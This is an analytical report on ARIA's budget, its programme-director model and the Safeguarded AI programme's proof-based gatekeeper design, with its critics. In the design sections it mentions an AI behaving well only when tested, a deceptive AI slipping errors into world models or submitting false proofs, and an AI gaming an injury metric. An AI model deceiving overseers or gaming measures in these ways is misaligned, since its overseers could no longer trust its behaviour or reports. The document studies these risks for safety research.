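Even without a cut, ARIA had committed to slightly more research in 2026–27 than its limit would cover. It was probably counting on some teams to run late and on programme directors to stop some projects. If the teams spent 15% less than planned, ARIA would have about £24 million for new agreements. A 30% cut would eliminate that money and take a further £42 million from teams that already had contracts.

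A cut in 2027–28 would do less damage to existing research if ministers announced it early. ARIA could still fund every agreement it had signed by March 2026, and nearly all the loss would fall on programmes that did not yet have contracts. Less money would be free for new work than the table shows, because ARIA will sign more agreements before then.

ARIA can also end future payments under its research agreements at 60 days' notice. Assuming teams spend evenly through the year, ARIA would have to give notice on 1 April on agreements that make up about 43% of the year's contracted work to save £72.6 million in 2026–27. If it waited until 1 October, ending every agreement would save only about £68 million, and ARIA would still exceed the reduced limit.

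The break clause is useful to a programme director who wants to drop a weak project, but it weakens ARIA's position in an argument with the Treasury. ARIA can't argue, as an agency locked into long contracts could, that a cut would save very little for years.

ARIA would decide where a cut fell, so it could protect Safeguarded AI completely or close it. In the two years to March 2026, it spent £16.9 million on Mathematics for Safe AI, so most of the programme's £59 million was unspent and could have been cut.

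### Money left unspent

ARIA spent £31.7 million (17%) less than its limit in 2025–26. It defended this in its accounts, saying that it "does not seek to maximise expenditure" because it moves money during the year as evidence comes in. This is a reasonable way to run risky research, because an official who has to use up a budget by 31 March will be tempted to start or continue bad projects.

The Treasury wants something slightly different. A year earlier, ARIA had reported that Treasury rules required it to keep as close as possible to its financial target. In its list of risks, ARIA acknowledges that spending too much or too little can affect budgets elsewhere in the department and at the Treasury. An agency can satisfy both sides by forecasting well, as ARIA did. In January 2026 it predicted that it would spend £150 million, give or take £15 million, and it finished £2.1 million above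 the midpoint.

ARIA cannot automatically keep money it doesn't spend. Under the government's Budget Exchange procedure, a department can give up money it will not need in one year and receive extra in the next. Money that DSIT held over from the previous year, partly through Budget Exchange, made up £34.3 million of the increase in its broadband budget for 2026–27. Only departments can use the procedure, so ARIA depends on DSIT to use it on its behalf.

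There is no sign that DSIT carried the £31.7 million forward. Its Supplementary Estimate left ARIA's capital limit for 2025–26 at £183.7 million, and ARIA's limit for 2026–27 stayed at the £220 million that DSIT had planned before it knew how the year would end. If DSIT had carried the money forward, one of these figures would probably have changed.

So ARIA seems to have lost the money, but its budget was not cut for leaving it unspent. The department may even have found the underspend convenient, since it could offset overspending elsewhere. But this is only one year's evidence, and the sums are about to grow. To use its whole limit in 2026–27, ARIA will have to spend 44% more than it did the year before. If it still falls 17% short of its limit in 2029–30, almost £70 million will go unspent, which would be an obvious target for a Treasury official looking for savings.

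### Why Labour kept paying

Labour took office in July 2024, when ARIA had spent very little of the money the Conservatives had promised it. The new government could have declared that the £800 million plan had lapsed, but it gave ARIA a limit of £183.9 million for 2025–26 and then the settlement to 2030. Malthouse asked whether DSIT had told ARIA to find savings while the Treasury was seeking money from every department before the Spending Review. Clifford said no, and Gur said he was not aware of any such request. By contrast, in August 2024 the government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, which it revived in the 2025 review with up to £750 million, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025*.

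ARIA's legal form explains little of its budget growth directly, because the Act allows a minister to pay it nothing. UKRI also exists by statute, but its budget is growing far more slowly. DSIT absorbed the UK Space Agency, an executive agency without statutory protection, in April 2026, yet DSIT's planned space funding still rises from £668 million in 2025–26 to £720 million in 2029–30. Legal form seems to have affected whether these organisations survived, while their budgets seem to have depended on other things.

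The Act may still have helped indirectly. It made ARIA hard to close, so ministers who cut its budget deeply would have kept paying staff who had little to do.

ARIA's small size better explains why nobody cut it in 2024. It spent £30.7 million that year, so cutting all of it would have saved almost nothing in a research budget of many billions. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that being a very small part of public research funding also allowed ARIA to be "very opinionated". But its size cannot explain why ministers then chose to more than double its budget. Size will also protect ARIA less as the budget approaches £400 million a year, which is more than DSIT plans to spend on the Met Office in 2029–30.

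ARIA's political supporters help explain the increase. Labour had backed the bill in 2021, despite complaining that it gave the agency no mission, so its ministers could fund ARIA without reversing the party's position. Patrick Vallance, one of ARIA's first board members, resigned on 16 July 2024 to become science minister in the department that sponsored ARIA. Clifford told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that this "probably helps".

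Clifford was close to the new government. At the time of that hearing he was leading work on AI opportunities for DSIT, unpaid and part-time, and he later became the Prime Minister's adviser on the subject. Lord Borwick asked whether advising the Secretary of State confused his independence as ARIA's chair. Clifford said he hoped the work had been an asset, because it gave him the credibility and personal relationships to make ARIA's case in the coming Spending Review. That was probably true, and good for ARIA's budget, but it also means that an agency set up to be independent of ministers was relying partly on its chair's friendly relations with them.

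ARIA's case also had to suit the government's priorities. Lord Drayson, a Labour peer and former science minister, asked Clifford and Gur how they would persuade the Treasury that ARIA's research would produce growth in Britain. Clifford argued that most of the benefit would come from people using new technology, whoever owned the companies that sold it. Drayson said he was not convinced. The following July, ARIA wrote in its annual report that it "supports the government's mission to fuel economic growth". Describing existing research in the government's language is much less serious than choosing research to please the government, but an agency that has to do it every few years may find it easier to start choosing research that way too.

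In June 2025 ARIA had its statute, a small budget, support from both main parties, a former board member as science minister and a chair who advised the Prime Minister. Any one of these might have been enough to prevent a cut, or the increase might have needed several at once, and the evidence cannot show how much each mattered. Much of the testimony about goodwill comes from Clifford and Gur, who had good reason to praise the department that funded ARIA. A Spending Review would be a harder test if ARIA had a larger budget to defend and neither its chair nor the science minister had helped to build the agency.

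## How a programme director won £59 million for provable AI safety

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", joined ARIA as a programme director in October 2023. Six months later he opened the first call for proposals in Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple, rather than a minister or a panel of academics, had chosen the subject, and Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, had approved it.

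### From job application to research contracts

ARIA opened its search for programme directors in February 2023, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24* (2024). The first question on the application form was what the applicant would do with up to £50 million to bring about a step change in human progress. Nearly 400 people applied. According to ARIA's *Introducing our Programme Directors* (2023), the agency spent just over 80 hours reading the applications, or about 12 minutes on each, then held 66 hours of interviews and a day for the finalists. It hired eight people.

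Dalrymple had been a research fellow in technical AI safety at Oxford. Before that he had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, led a neuroscience collaboration and worked as a senior engineer at Twitter. He had spent five years developing his ideas about how mathematics could make AI trustworthy, so by hiring him ARIA more or less chose the subject too. But Gur told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that ARIA's second group of directors each had to come up with at least one other idea before pursuing the one they had arrived with.

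A new director starts by defining an "opportunity space", a broad area in which to design a programme later. Gur told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the area should matter greatly to society, be underexplored and be ripe for a breakthrough. Dalrymple (2023) published his on 23 November, proposing that scientific models of the world, combined with mathematical proofs, might make powerful AI safe to use. In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2023), an early text on the same area, ARIA invited anybody to send in two pages of comments and promised to read them all.

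In February 2024 Dalrymple published a programme thesis with a specific goal and a plan for reaching it, and asked for comments again. He had intended to fund practical applications last. After readers questioned whether anyone would be able to use the results, ARIA moved that funding call up to second, so that future users could influence the tools. The consultation also led ARIA, in a later revision, to widen the machine-learning work to include methods with weaker guarantees. The programme's central bet on mathematical proof did not change.

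Before a director can spend anything on a programme, ARIA reviews the thesis internally. Gur gave the Lords committee four tests:

1. Success would have a reasonable chance of being transformative.
2. The programme differs from what other funders already support.
3. Its aims are clear enough for researchers to respond to, and will not keep changing.
4. The director has dealt with its ethical, social and regulatory implications.

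The chief executive makes the decision. Safeguarded AI did well on the second test, but only part of it met the third, because Dalrymple was still working out how to organise the machine-learning research when the first call opened. The budget was larger than some people had expected. When the thesis appeared, *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a commentary on an AI safety forum, predicted that he would have between £10 million and £50 million to give out over three years.

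Dalrymple started with a small part of the money. In the first call, ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for 10 to 16 theory projects, because most of the thesis depended on whether the theory made progress. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Proposal Guidelines* (2024) limited proposals to four pages and required applicants to explain what they would work on if ARIA turned them down. ARIA skipped its usual preliminary round of short concept papers, and Dalrymple met the shortlisted applicants before the final selection.

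Later calls offered £5.4 million for applications, £14.2 million for software and user interfaces, and £3.4 million for research on how society should set safety requirements. Together with the first call and an estimated £1.9 million for a second year of theory, these come to £28.4 million, just under half the budget. In its *Request for EOI TA2* (2024), which invited expressions of interest in the machine-learning work, ARIA said it would choose a single organisation to do that work. It dropped this plan in late 2025.

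| Date | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| February to September 2023 | Choosing eight directors from nearly 400 applicants | ARIA |
| 23 November 2023 | Publishing the opportunity space | Dalrymple |
| February 2024 | Publishing the thesis for comment | Dalrymple |
| By 11 April 2024 | Approving the programme and its budget | Gur |
| 11 April to 28 May 2024 | First call for proposals | Dalrymple |
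| By 10 July 2024 | Choosing the first teams | Dalrymple, with advice from outside reviewers and Gur's approval |
| During the contracts | Continuing, redirecting or stopping projects | Dalrymple |

### How a research council would have done it

A research council's panel usually works from several specialists' comments on each application, which tends to favour proposals that most reviewers like. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of ten. The first gets 7 from everybody, while the second gets 10 from three reviewers and 2 from the other two, for an average of 6.8. A panel that goes by averages will fund the first.

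Gur would have been more interested in the second. He told the Lords committee that when he polled experts about a new programme, he wanted about half to think it brilliant and half to think it "a total waste". If they all thought it brilliant, he said, it was probably happening already, and if they all thought it hopeless, it was probably a bad idea.

ARIA uses outside reviewers, but they only advise. Gur described panels at which a reviewer insisted on funding the best-known person in the field, but the programme director chose a postdoctoral researcher whose idea fitted the programme better. Directors do overrule reviewers, then, though his account doesn't show that they are right to do so.

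In a grant competition for medical research, reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues ran the competition at a leading research university and assigned proposals to reviewers at random, which produced 2,130 pairings of reviewer and proposal (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). The experiment measured scores and not research results, so some of the novel proposals may have deserved their low scores.

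On the other side, *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Grants with better review scores produced more publications, citations and patents. Panels can evidently tell stronger proposals from weaker ones, at least among those they fund. But Li and Agha could not observe what rejected applicants would have done with the money, so they could have found the same results even if panels had rejected every strange and brilliant idea.

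The closest evidence on ARIA's method comes from ARPA-E, the American energy agency where Gur was a founding programme director. Goldstein and Kearney (2018), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that ARPA-E's programme directors used their discretion to fund proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. So programme directors do seem to choose different research from panels. It is much harder to establish whether they choose better research, since the main argument for the model is that a few huge successes will outweigh many failures, and those successes may take decades to appear.

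The two systems also differ after the award. A council grant normally gives a researcher a fixed sum for a plan written in advance, and the council seldom intervenes if the work is merely disappointing. ARIA's directors review every project each quarter and grade it red, amber or green. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs a programme on cheaper AI hardware, moved to close two projects after about six months because they were not what he had expected. In Safeguarded AI, the teams building software and interfaces had contracts of 27 or 30 months, but ARIA would decide after 12 months whether to continue. If a problem proved intractable or badly posed, the theorists could switch to another after discussing it with Dalrymple.

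Allison Gardner, a Labour MP and former researcher, doubted that this was much of an improvement. She told Gur that difficult projects may only just have their equipment working after three years, and that researchers then waste time looking for new money. Gur agreed that there was a tension, but said that programmes last three to five years because their assumptions go out of date, and that a successful one could lead to a second or third. Safeguarded AI could face the problem Gardner described, since Dalrymple's thesis allowed up to 15 years to reach its most ambitious goal.

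### What was unusual about the bet

In early 2024 most work on AI safety consisted of testing models and training them to behave better. Dalrymple wrote in his thesis that very little research was going into quantitative guarantees, because some people thought they were impossible and others thought they would take too long and be worth too little. He wanted to prove both groups wrong within a few years, and to demonstrate the result in an industry where it could be worth billions of pounds.

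His choice of mathematics was also unusual. The theory call drew heavily on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies structures through the relationships between them. It is attractive here because it gives precise rules for building large systems out of smaller ones. For example, models of an epidemic and a power grid may use different mathematics, but a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, so anyone trying to prove that the grid is safe may need to combine them. The call listed so many specialised techniques that ARIA told applicants it did not expect anyone to know them all.

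ARIA was also open to people whom a research council might not have funded. Individuals, companies and charities could apply alongside universities. In its theory call, ARIA welcomed junior researchers as project leaders, offered to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time, and invited people who make mathematics videos to help explain the more obscure ideas to engineers.

For these reasons, a single council panel probably would not have approved the whole programme. A council might well have funded many of the pieces, since category theory and formal verification are both established academic subjects, but it would have struggled to give one person £59 million to combine them in pursuit of a goal that most experts doubted. Dalrymple was also less isolated than the phrase "few backers" suggests. In 2024 he published a paper on the general approach, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with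 co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

### Yoshua Bengio's role

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, for his work on deep learning. He became the programme's scientific director on 7 August 2024, after ARIA had set the budget and run the first call. According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), he was to advise on the science and strategy of the whole programme, particularly machine learning and applications. Dalrymple still made the decisions. Bengio's reputation must have made the programme look less eccentric, but he had co-written the paper behind it, so he was not an independent check on its assumptions.

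Bengio has probably given up the role. ARIA's programme page did not list him as a team member in November 2026, and his slides for an October 2025 talk, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), listed only his positions at the University of Montréal and two research organisations, LawZero and Mila. Neither source is conclusive, because people often leave advisory posts off such lists, and there is no known announcement of his departure. But ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning plan and redirected the applications work, so little remains of the job it described in 2024.

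### How the model keeps politicians out

Ministers cannot choose ARIA's programmes, so a minister who disliked Safeguarded AI would have had to change Dalrymple's mind or Gur's, as there was no committee to fill with allies. One named person was responsible for the programme, so political pressure would also have been harder to disguise as a collective change of view.

Short appointments help too. Gur said they gave directors a "purity of incentives", since people who know they will leave in a few years have less reason to please their boss. That is plausible, though a director near the end of a term might want to please a future employer instead.

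Ministers appoint most of the board's members and could have tried to influence individual programmes through the board. Clifford told the Lords committee that the board had decided not to intervene in individual programmes and would concentrate on ARIA's principles, its risk appetite and the performance of its executives. This decision closes a gap in the Act, but a new chair could persuade the other members to reverse it without asking Parliament.

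ARIA's research on cooling the climate has tested these arrangements more severely than Safeguarded AI has. The programme continued despite a public backlash, and Clifford thanked the Secretary of State for an "extremely robust defence of ARIA's independence". He called the episode a crucial test that ARIA and the department had passed. But the minister supported ARIA, so the episode is better evidence of political goodwill than of what would happen if a minister joined the critics.

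### Relying on one person's judgement

The same concentration of authority means one person's mistake can shape a whole programme. The main check on Dalrymple was Gur, a materials scientist who by 2025 was overseeing 16 directors in fields from neuroscience to robotics. Gur argued that ARIA's small size made this manageable. If he and the directors sat around a table, he said, one of them could explain any given project the agency was funding.

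It is hard to tell how strict Gur was in approving programmes. Clifford had worried that the first eight directors might produce only four programmes, but all eight launched one, two of them jointly. That could mean that ARIA had hired well and made the directors improve weak plans before approving them, or that anyone hired as a director was almost certain to get the money. In September 2025 Gur said he expected to hold back at least one of the next six or seven programmes because it would not be good enough in time.

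Outsiders have little power to challenge ARIA's decisions. Its climate-cooling programme has an independent committee that can see all the project information and publish its concerns without permission, but cannot stop anything. Gur defended this limit, arguing that a committee with a veto would choose only what everybody could accept. The notice for Safeguarded AI's applications call on the government's procurement website, Find a Tender (2024), has "Not Applicable" in the entry for a body to review disputed awards. The Act also exempts ARIA from freedom of information law, whereas DARPA is subject to the American equivalent. When MPs raised this, Clifford replied that ARIA publishes far more than the law requires. That seems fair at present, but ARIA could end its voluntary publishing at any time.

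Conflicts of interest are a particular risk in a field with few specialists, because many of the best applicants will already know the director. ARIA asked applicants in its *Safeguarded AI TA1.4 Proposal Guidelines* (2024) to describe any perceived conflict with the director, and it does not let directors fund work in which they have a financial interest. It was slower to address conflicts that could arise when directors leave. In September 2025, Kit Malthouse asked what would prevent a director from joining an organisation to which they had just given £10 million. Gur said that a policy was in development and that he hoped to take it to the next board meeting, about four weeks later. The question had become more pressing because ARIA had deliberately recruited more directors from industry.

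Baroness Young also asked whether programmes would suffer when their directors left after such short appointments. Gur acknowledged that ARIA could lose knowledge and momentum, and said that it would reduce the risk by overlapping its groups of directors. When Nora Ammann took over Safeguarded AI from Dalrymple in 2026, she had worked on the programme since before its launch, and he stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA left the contracts for the mathematical tools unchanged. A programme without such a deputy would have been much more vulnerable to a change of director, because a new director can rewrite the thesis and may have no attachment to the old one.

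## The original Safeguarded AI design and whether it could work

ARIA could fund Safeguarded AI without first convincing a minister or a panel of academics, so the £59 million is little evidence that the plan was sound. The idea comes from two documents of 2024. One is Dalrymple's programme thesis, and the other is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee depends on three components:

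- A world model describes mathematically the environment in which the AI acts, including what is uncertain about it.
- A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

The researchers traced this structure to a problem-solving program from 1961. They wanted to apply it to AI that might be more capable than the people using it.

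Dalrymple and colleagues argued that testing alone could not provide a quantitative guarantee. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. An AI system that could recognise a test might also behave well only during the test. They compared AI to bridge-building before engineers had a good theory of it. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade.

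### The plan step by step

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI system to decide when to charge and discharge the batteries on its network. Under the plan that ARIA published in 2024, the work would go roughly like this:

1. **Describe the world.** Engineers write a mathematical model of demand, power stations and batteries. AI models of roughly human ability help by extracting equations from scientific papers and figures from measurements, but people review every change.
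2. **Define what is acceptable.** The company, its customers and others with a stake in the network agree on which outcomes to avoid and how unlikely these must be. Engineers turn the agreement into a formula.
3. **Train a controller.** Starting from a powerful AI model, engineers train a neural network to run the batteries in a way that is easy to verify. Whenever the verifier finds a situation in which the network would break the specification, they add it to the training data.
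4. **Find a proof.** An AI model searches for a proof certificate, a mathematical object showing that the controller meets the specification in the world model.
5. **Check the proof.** A small program, which people have itself formally verified, checks the certificate.
6. **Admit or refuse the controller.** The company connects the controller to the network only if the certificate passes.
7. **Watch it in use.** Software compares incoming data with the world model, and a simpler backup controller takes over if something looks wrong.

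Dalrymple called this safeguard a gatekeeper. The AI behind it could be far more capable than any human, but it could act only through a controller that had passed the check.

The thesis included a sample specification that required the controller to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have come to no harm if the controller had done nothing. Without this comparison, a power cut that a storm would have caused anyway would count against the controller.

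Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking a finished sudoku is much quicker than solving it. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. A correct checker would reject every false certificate a deceptive AI submitted. The AI could do more damage by slipping a mistake into the world model or the specification, so people have to review both.

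Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, and in ARIA's 2024 thesis he gave each of them a sceptical claim to disprove.

| Original technical area | Part of the plan | Claim to disprove |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, scaffolding (later called tooling) | The language for models, specifications and certificates (steps 1, 2 and 4), the checker (step 5), and the screens on which people review the work and monitor the system (steps 1, 2 and 7) | Nobody can specify formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world |
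| TA2, machine learning | AI that helps to write models, trains controllers and searches for proofs (steps 1, 3 and 4), and ways for people to agree on acceptable risks (steps 2 and 6) | A controller with such a proof could not compete economically |
| TA3, applications | All seven steps in a working organisation | Nobody would use such systems while mainstream AI was available |

The areas also had different rules on secrecy. TA1 teams would publish their code so that rival companies or countries could check one another's certificates. TA2 teams would work in a secure environment, because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for a harmful one.

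### The mathematics of one certificate

One useful kind of certificate is a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. It works like a danger score. Let x be the state of the system, for instance the amount of energy in the company's batteries, and let V(x) be the score for that state. The score has to meet three conditions:

1. V(x) is never negative.
2. V(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
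3. From any safe state x, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than V(x).

If all three hold, the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state from x is at most V(x). *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* by Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2023) proves this. To see why it is true, suppose the score starts at 0.02, and imagine all the ways the future could go, stopping each one if it becomes unsafe. By the third condition, the average score across these futures never exceeds 0.02. Each unsafe future has a score of at least 1, and no future has a negative score, so at most 2% of the futures can be unsafe, however long the system runs.

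Now suppose that the energy reserve rises by one unit each hour with probability 3/4 and falls by one unit with probability 1/4. It has no upper limit, and the only unsafe state is an empty reserve. Take V(x) = (1/3)^x as the score. It is never negative, and at zero units it equals 1. The expected score after an hour is

3/4 × (1/3)^(x+1) + 1/4 × (1/3)^(x−1) = (1/3)^x × (1/4 + 3/4) = (1/3)^x

which is the same as the current score, so the third condition holds too. Starting from 7 units, the chance that the reserve ever runs out is therefore at most (1/3)^7, which is 1/2187 or about 0.05%. If the specification allows a risk of one in a thousand, the gatekeeper will admit this system.

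Anybody can check this certificate with a line of algebra. Finding a score for a realistic system is much harder, and researchers now often train a neural network to do it. Abate and colleagues train the network on a sample of states and then use a logic solver to search every possible state for one that breaks a condition. If the solver finds one, they add it to the sample and train again. If the solver proves none exists, the certificate is valid. Safeguarded AI paid for part of this work, which appeared in a journal in April 2026.

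Other researchers train the controller and its certificate together. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated task of moving through nine rooms with random disturbances. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) presents a certificate for a neural network that balances an upside-down pendulum, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the conditions on the certificate to guide the controller's training. An electricity network has far more components than a pendulum. These methods also require someone to supply equations for how the system moves.

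### When the model is wrong

Suppose the reserve really rises with probability 0.6, not 0.75. The chance of running out from 7 units is then (2/3)^7, or about 5.9%, which is 128 times the limit on the certificate. The third condition fails in the real world because the expected score grows by 40% each hour. The checker did not catch this because it tested the proof only against the model, where the proof was valid, and the model was wrong about the probability.

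The engineers could have protected themselves by admitting that they didn't know the probability and giving the verifier only a lower bound of 0.6. The score (2/3)^x meets the conditions for every probability in that range, so the certificate would have given the correct limit of 5.9%, and the gatekeeper would have refused the system. To get the risk back below 1/2187, the company would need to start with 19 units of energy instead of 7. Because admitting uncertainty can mean that a system needs more energy to pass, a company has a reason to claim more confidence in its model than it has.

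Monitoring offers some protection against a wrong model. Over 100 hours, the company would expect the reserve to rise about 75 times. If it rose only 60 times, the engineers should doubt the model, since a count that low would occur less than once in a thousand if the model were right. But when a reserve with these true odds runs out, it does so after only 35 hours on average, so the warning would often come too late.

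ARIA's 2024 thesis therefore included a stricter option. Before every action, a fast verifier has to confirm that a backup controller could still very probably return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over, since the previous step's check already confirmed that it could very probably recover from this point. The backup only has to keep the system safe, without saving money or performing well.

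Switching off the AI might be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. But a backup that relies on the same wrong model as the main controller could fail too. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a backup with a less demanding specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings.

They also suggested approving controllers for limited periods. If the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1% and one step per hour, that minimum is about 98% for a day but only 37% for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The company would have much more reason to trust a controller that had to pass a new check every day, provided somebody kept the model up to date.

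### Modelling people and biology

The most serious objection is that nobody can write an adequate world model for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued this in his August 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed a system that would allow a laboratory to make a DNA sequence only if the risk of harmful uses was below a set limit. Dickson replied that scientists would have to simulate a body of some 36 trillion cells for years to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person. In 2022 a leading research team had simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life.

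In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argued more broadly that a guarantee relative to a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend the time studying the dangers directly, though he likes formal verification and wants it to be part of a portfolio of safety research.

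One commenter on Dickson's essay complained that he had attacked an impossible task instead of the narrower ones in the paper. For example, preventing a DNA synthesis machine from making certain known pathogens requires a list of them but no simulation of the body. That is a good answer for known pathogens, but the same paper also includes the proposal to limit the risk of any given sequence, and Dickson's criticism of that proposal seems right.

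Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that the model allow a whole range of human behaviour instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe for all of it. A battery controller, for example, might have to cope with any demand between the lowest and highest plausible levels. This can work when people affect the system in only a few ways. If they can do almost anything, the verifier will either reject every useful system or approve one based on an assumption about people that may be false.

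They also argued that all safety methods rely on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. That's true, and explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, but they are not more likely to be correct. Their boldest reply was that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate models of the world are possible. But such an AI might predict people well without anyone being able to understand or check how. The researchers themselves doubted that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate.

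Dalrymple tried to avoid the problem in the programme's early work. ARIA's 2024 thesis required applications to be ones that scientists already understood and could measure, and where small errors in the starting data would not make the outcome unpredictable. Electricity networks largely met these criteria, but infectious disease and the weather, also on his list of candidates, fit them less well.

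### Specifications that leave something out

A lift that never moves meets a specification that only forbids moving with the doors open, but it's useless. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) showed that real specifications can have similar gaps that are harder to spot. In one example, an AI model had written a specification for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. The specification required every item in the answer to be in both lists and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Researchers found the gap with an automated test that checks whether a specification rejects wrong answers.

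Harm is much harder to define than a common item. Developers could substitute something measurable, such as the number of reported injuries. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that a measure which normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a powerful AI optimises for it. For example, the AI might find ways to make people report fewer injuries.

They replied that engineers already write adequate specifications for many limited purposes, such as keeping robots from hitting things. AI could help by suggesting missing requirements, or by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. They added that most other approaches to AI safety also have to state formally what an AI should aim for. An explicit specification also has a political advantage, because regulators and the public can read it and object.

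This is a good defence of writing specifications down, but critics can object only to the omissions they notice. A short list of unacceptable outcomes may cover nearly everything that matters for a battery controller, but nobody knows how to write such a list for a chatbot that advises millions of people.

### Whether developers would adopt it

Even if the plan worked, AI companies might ignore it because ordinary AI would be cheaper and more capable. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that formally verified software could beat machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He also doubted that companies could avoid the problem by building AI tools that only give advice, because somebody would soon ask such a tool for the best action, connect the answer to a robot and repeat.

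Dalrymple's plan partly avoids the first criticism, since his controllers would be neural networks rather than hand-written software. But a controller that has to be easy to verify may still perform worse than one that doesn't. His answer was to start in areas where AI isn't used because it is too unreliable, such as electricity networks and medical devices. A company in one of these areas would compare the verified controller with its existing methods, and might gain a lot even if the controller was less capable than the best unverified AI.

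Dalrymple and colleagues also expected the costs to fall over time. A developer has to repeat thorough tests for every new AI system, but could reuse a good specification and good verification tools.

The design would not stop a company from building the most powerful AI it could without any guarantee. In a simple game-theoretic model in ARIA's 2024 thesis, rival developers would have reason to agree to use advanced AI only behind gatekeepers if the approach would make superhuman AI safe to release within about 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist and a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, preferred to rely on the law. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he proposed banning AI with general human-level abilities unless it had quantitative safety limits, as countries ban the sale of drugs without them.

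Tegmark's proposal would answer the objection if governments, ideally most of them, adopted it. ARIA had no power to make them do so, and it later dropped the gatekeeper goal, partly because it thought timely international agreement had become less likely.

### Large networks in the open world

The neural networks behind chatbots contain billions of numbers. Hatfield-Dodds said that even a small network, with a few billion numbers, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round these numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact may not apply to the network as it runs.

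The plan did not require a proof about everything such a network might do, because the verifier would check the controller, while the large models would help to write the world model and search for proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues pointed out that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can specify that the car must not hit one. This approach works for an AI that chooses battery settings but helps much less with one that holds conversations, because the effects of a conversation depend on what the listener does next.

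Tegmark proposed extracting an understandable program from the network and verifying the program instead of the network. In what he called a toy example, an automated tool analysed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. The researchers then proved the program correct for all numbers. Addition has a short, exact description, but there may be none for most of what a language model has learned.

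Dickson raised a more practical difficulty in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A customer who receives a valid proof about a machine still has to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof and has no faulty part or hidden back door. Formal verification had helped to land a rover on Mars in 2021, but it covered only bugs in the onboard software. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and by one analysis software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested hardware that would erase its secret keys if it detected tampering. In May 2026 ARIA still listed the link between a proof and the real system as a matter for further research.

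Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He said that engineers had not used formal methods widely in the past, but that AI would soon become much better at mathematics and people would face much more powerful adversaries. AI has since become much better at mathematics, as he predicted.

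### What AI-written proofs have changed

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that guaranteeing even fairly simple properties of software required highly specialised labour. The standard example is seL4, the verified core of an operating system, whose developers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software. Adam Langley recalled this example in *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026). He had written a simple decompression program in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and wanted to prove several properties that a fast version would rely on. AI models proved them in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to change some of his code.

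AI has since produced much larger proofs. The Lean project (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026) applied AI agents to three existing software projects with almost no human labour. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had published a formal proof of the theorem with 13 million lines of Lean.

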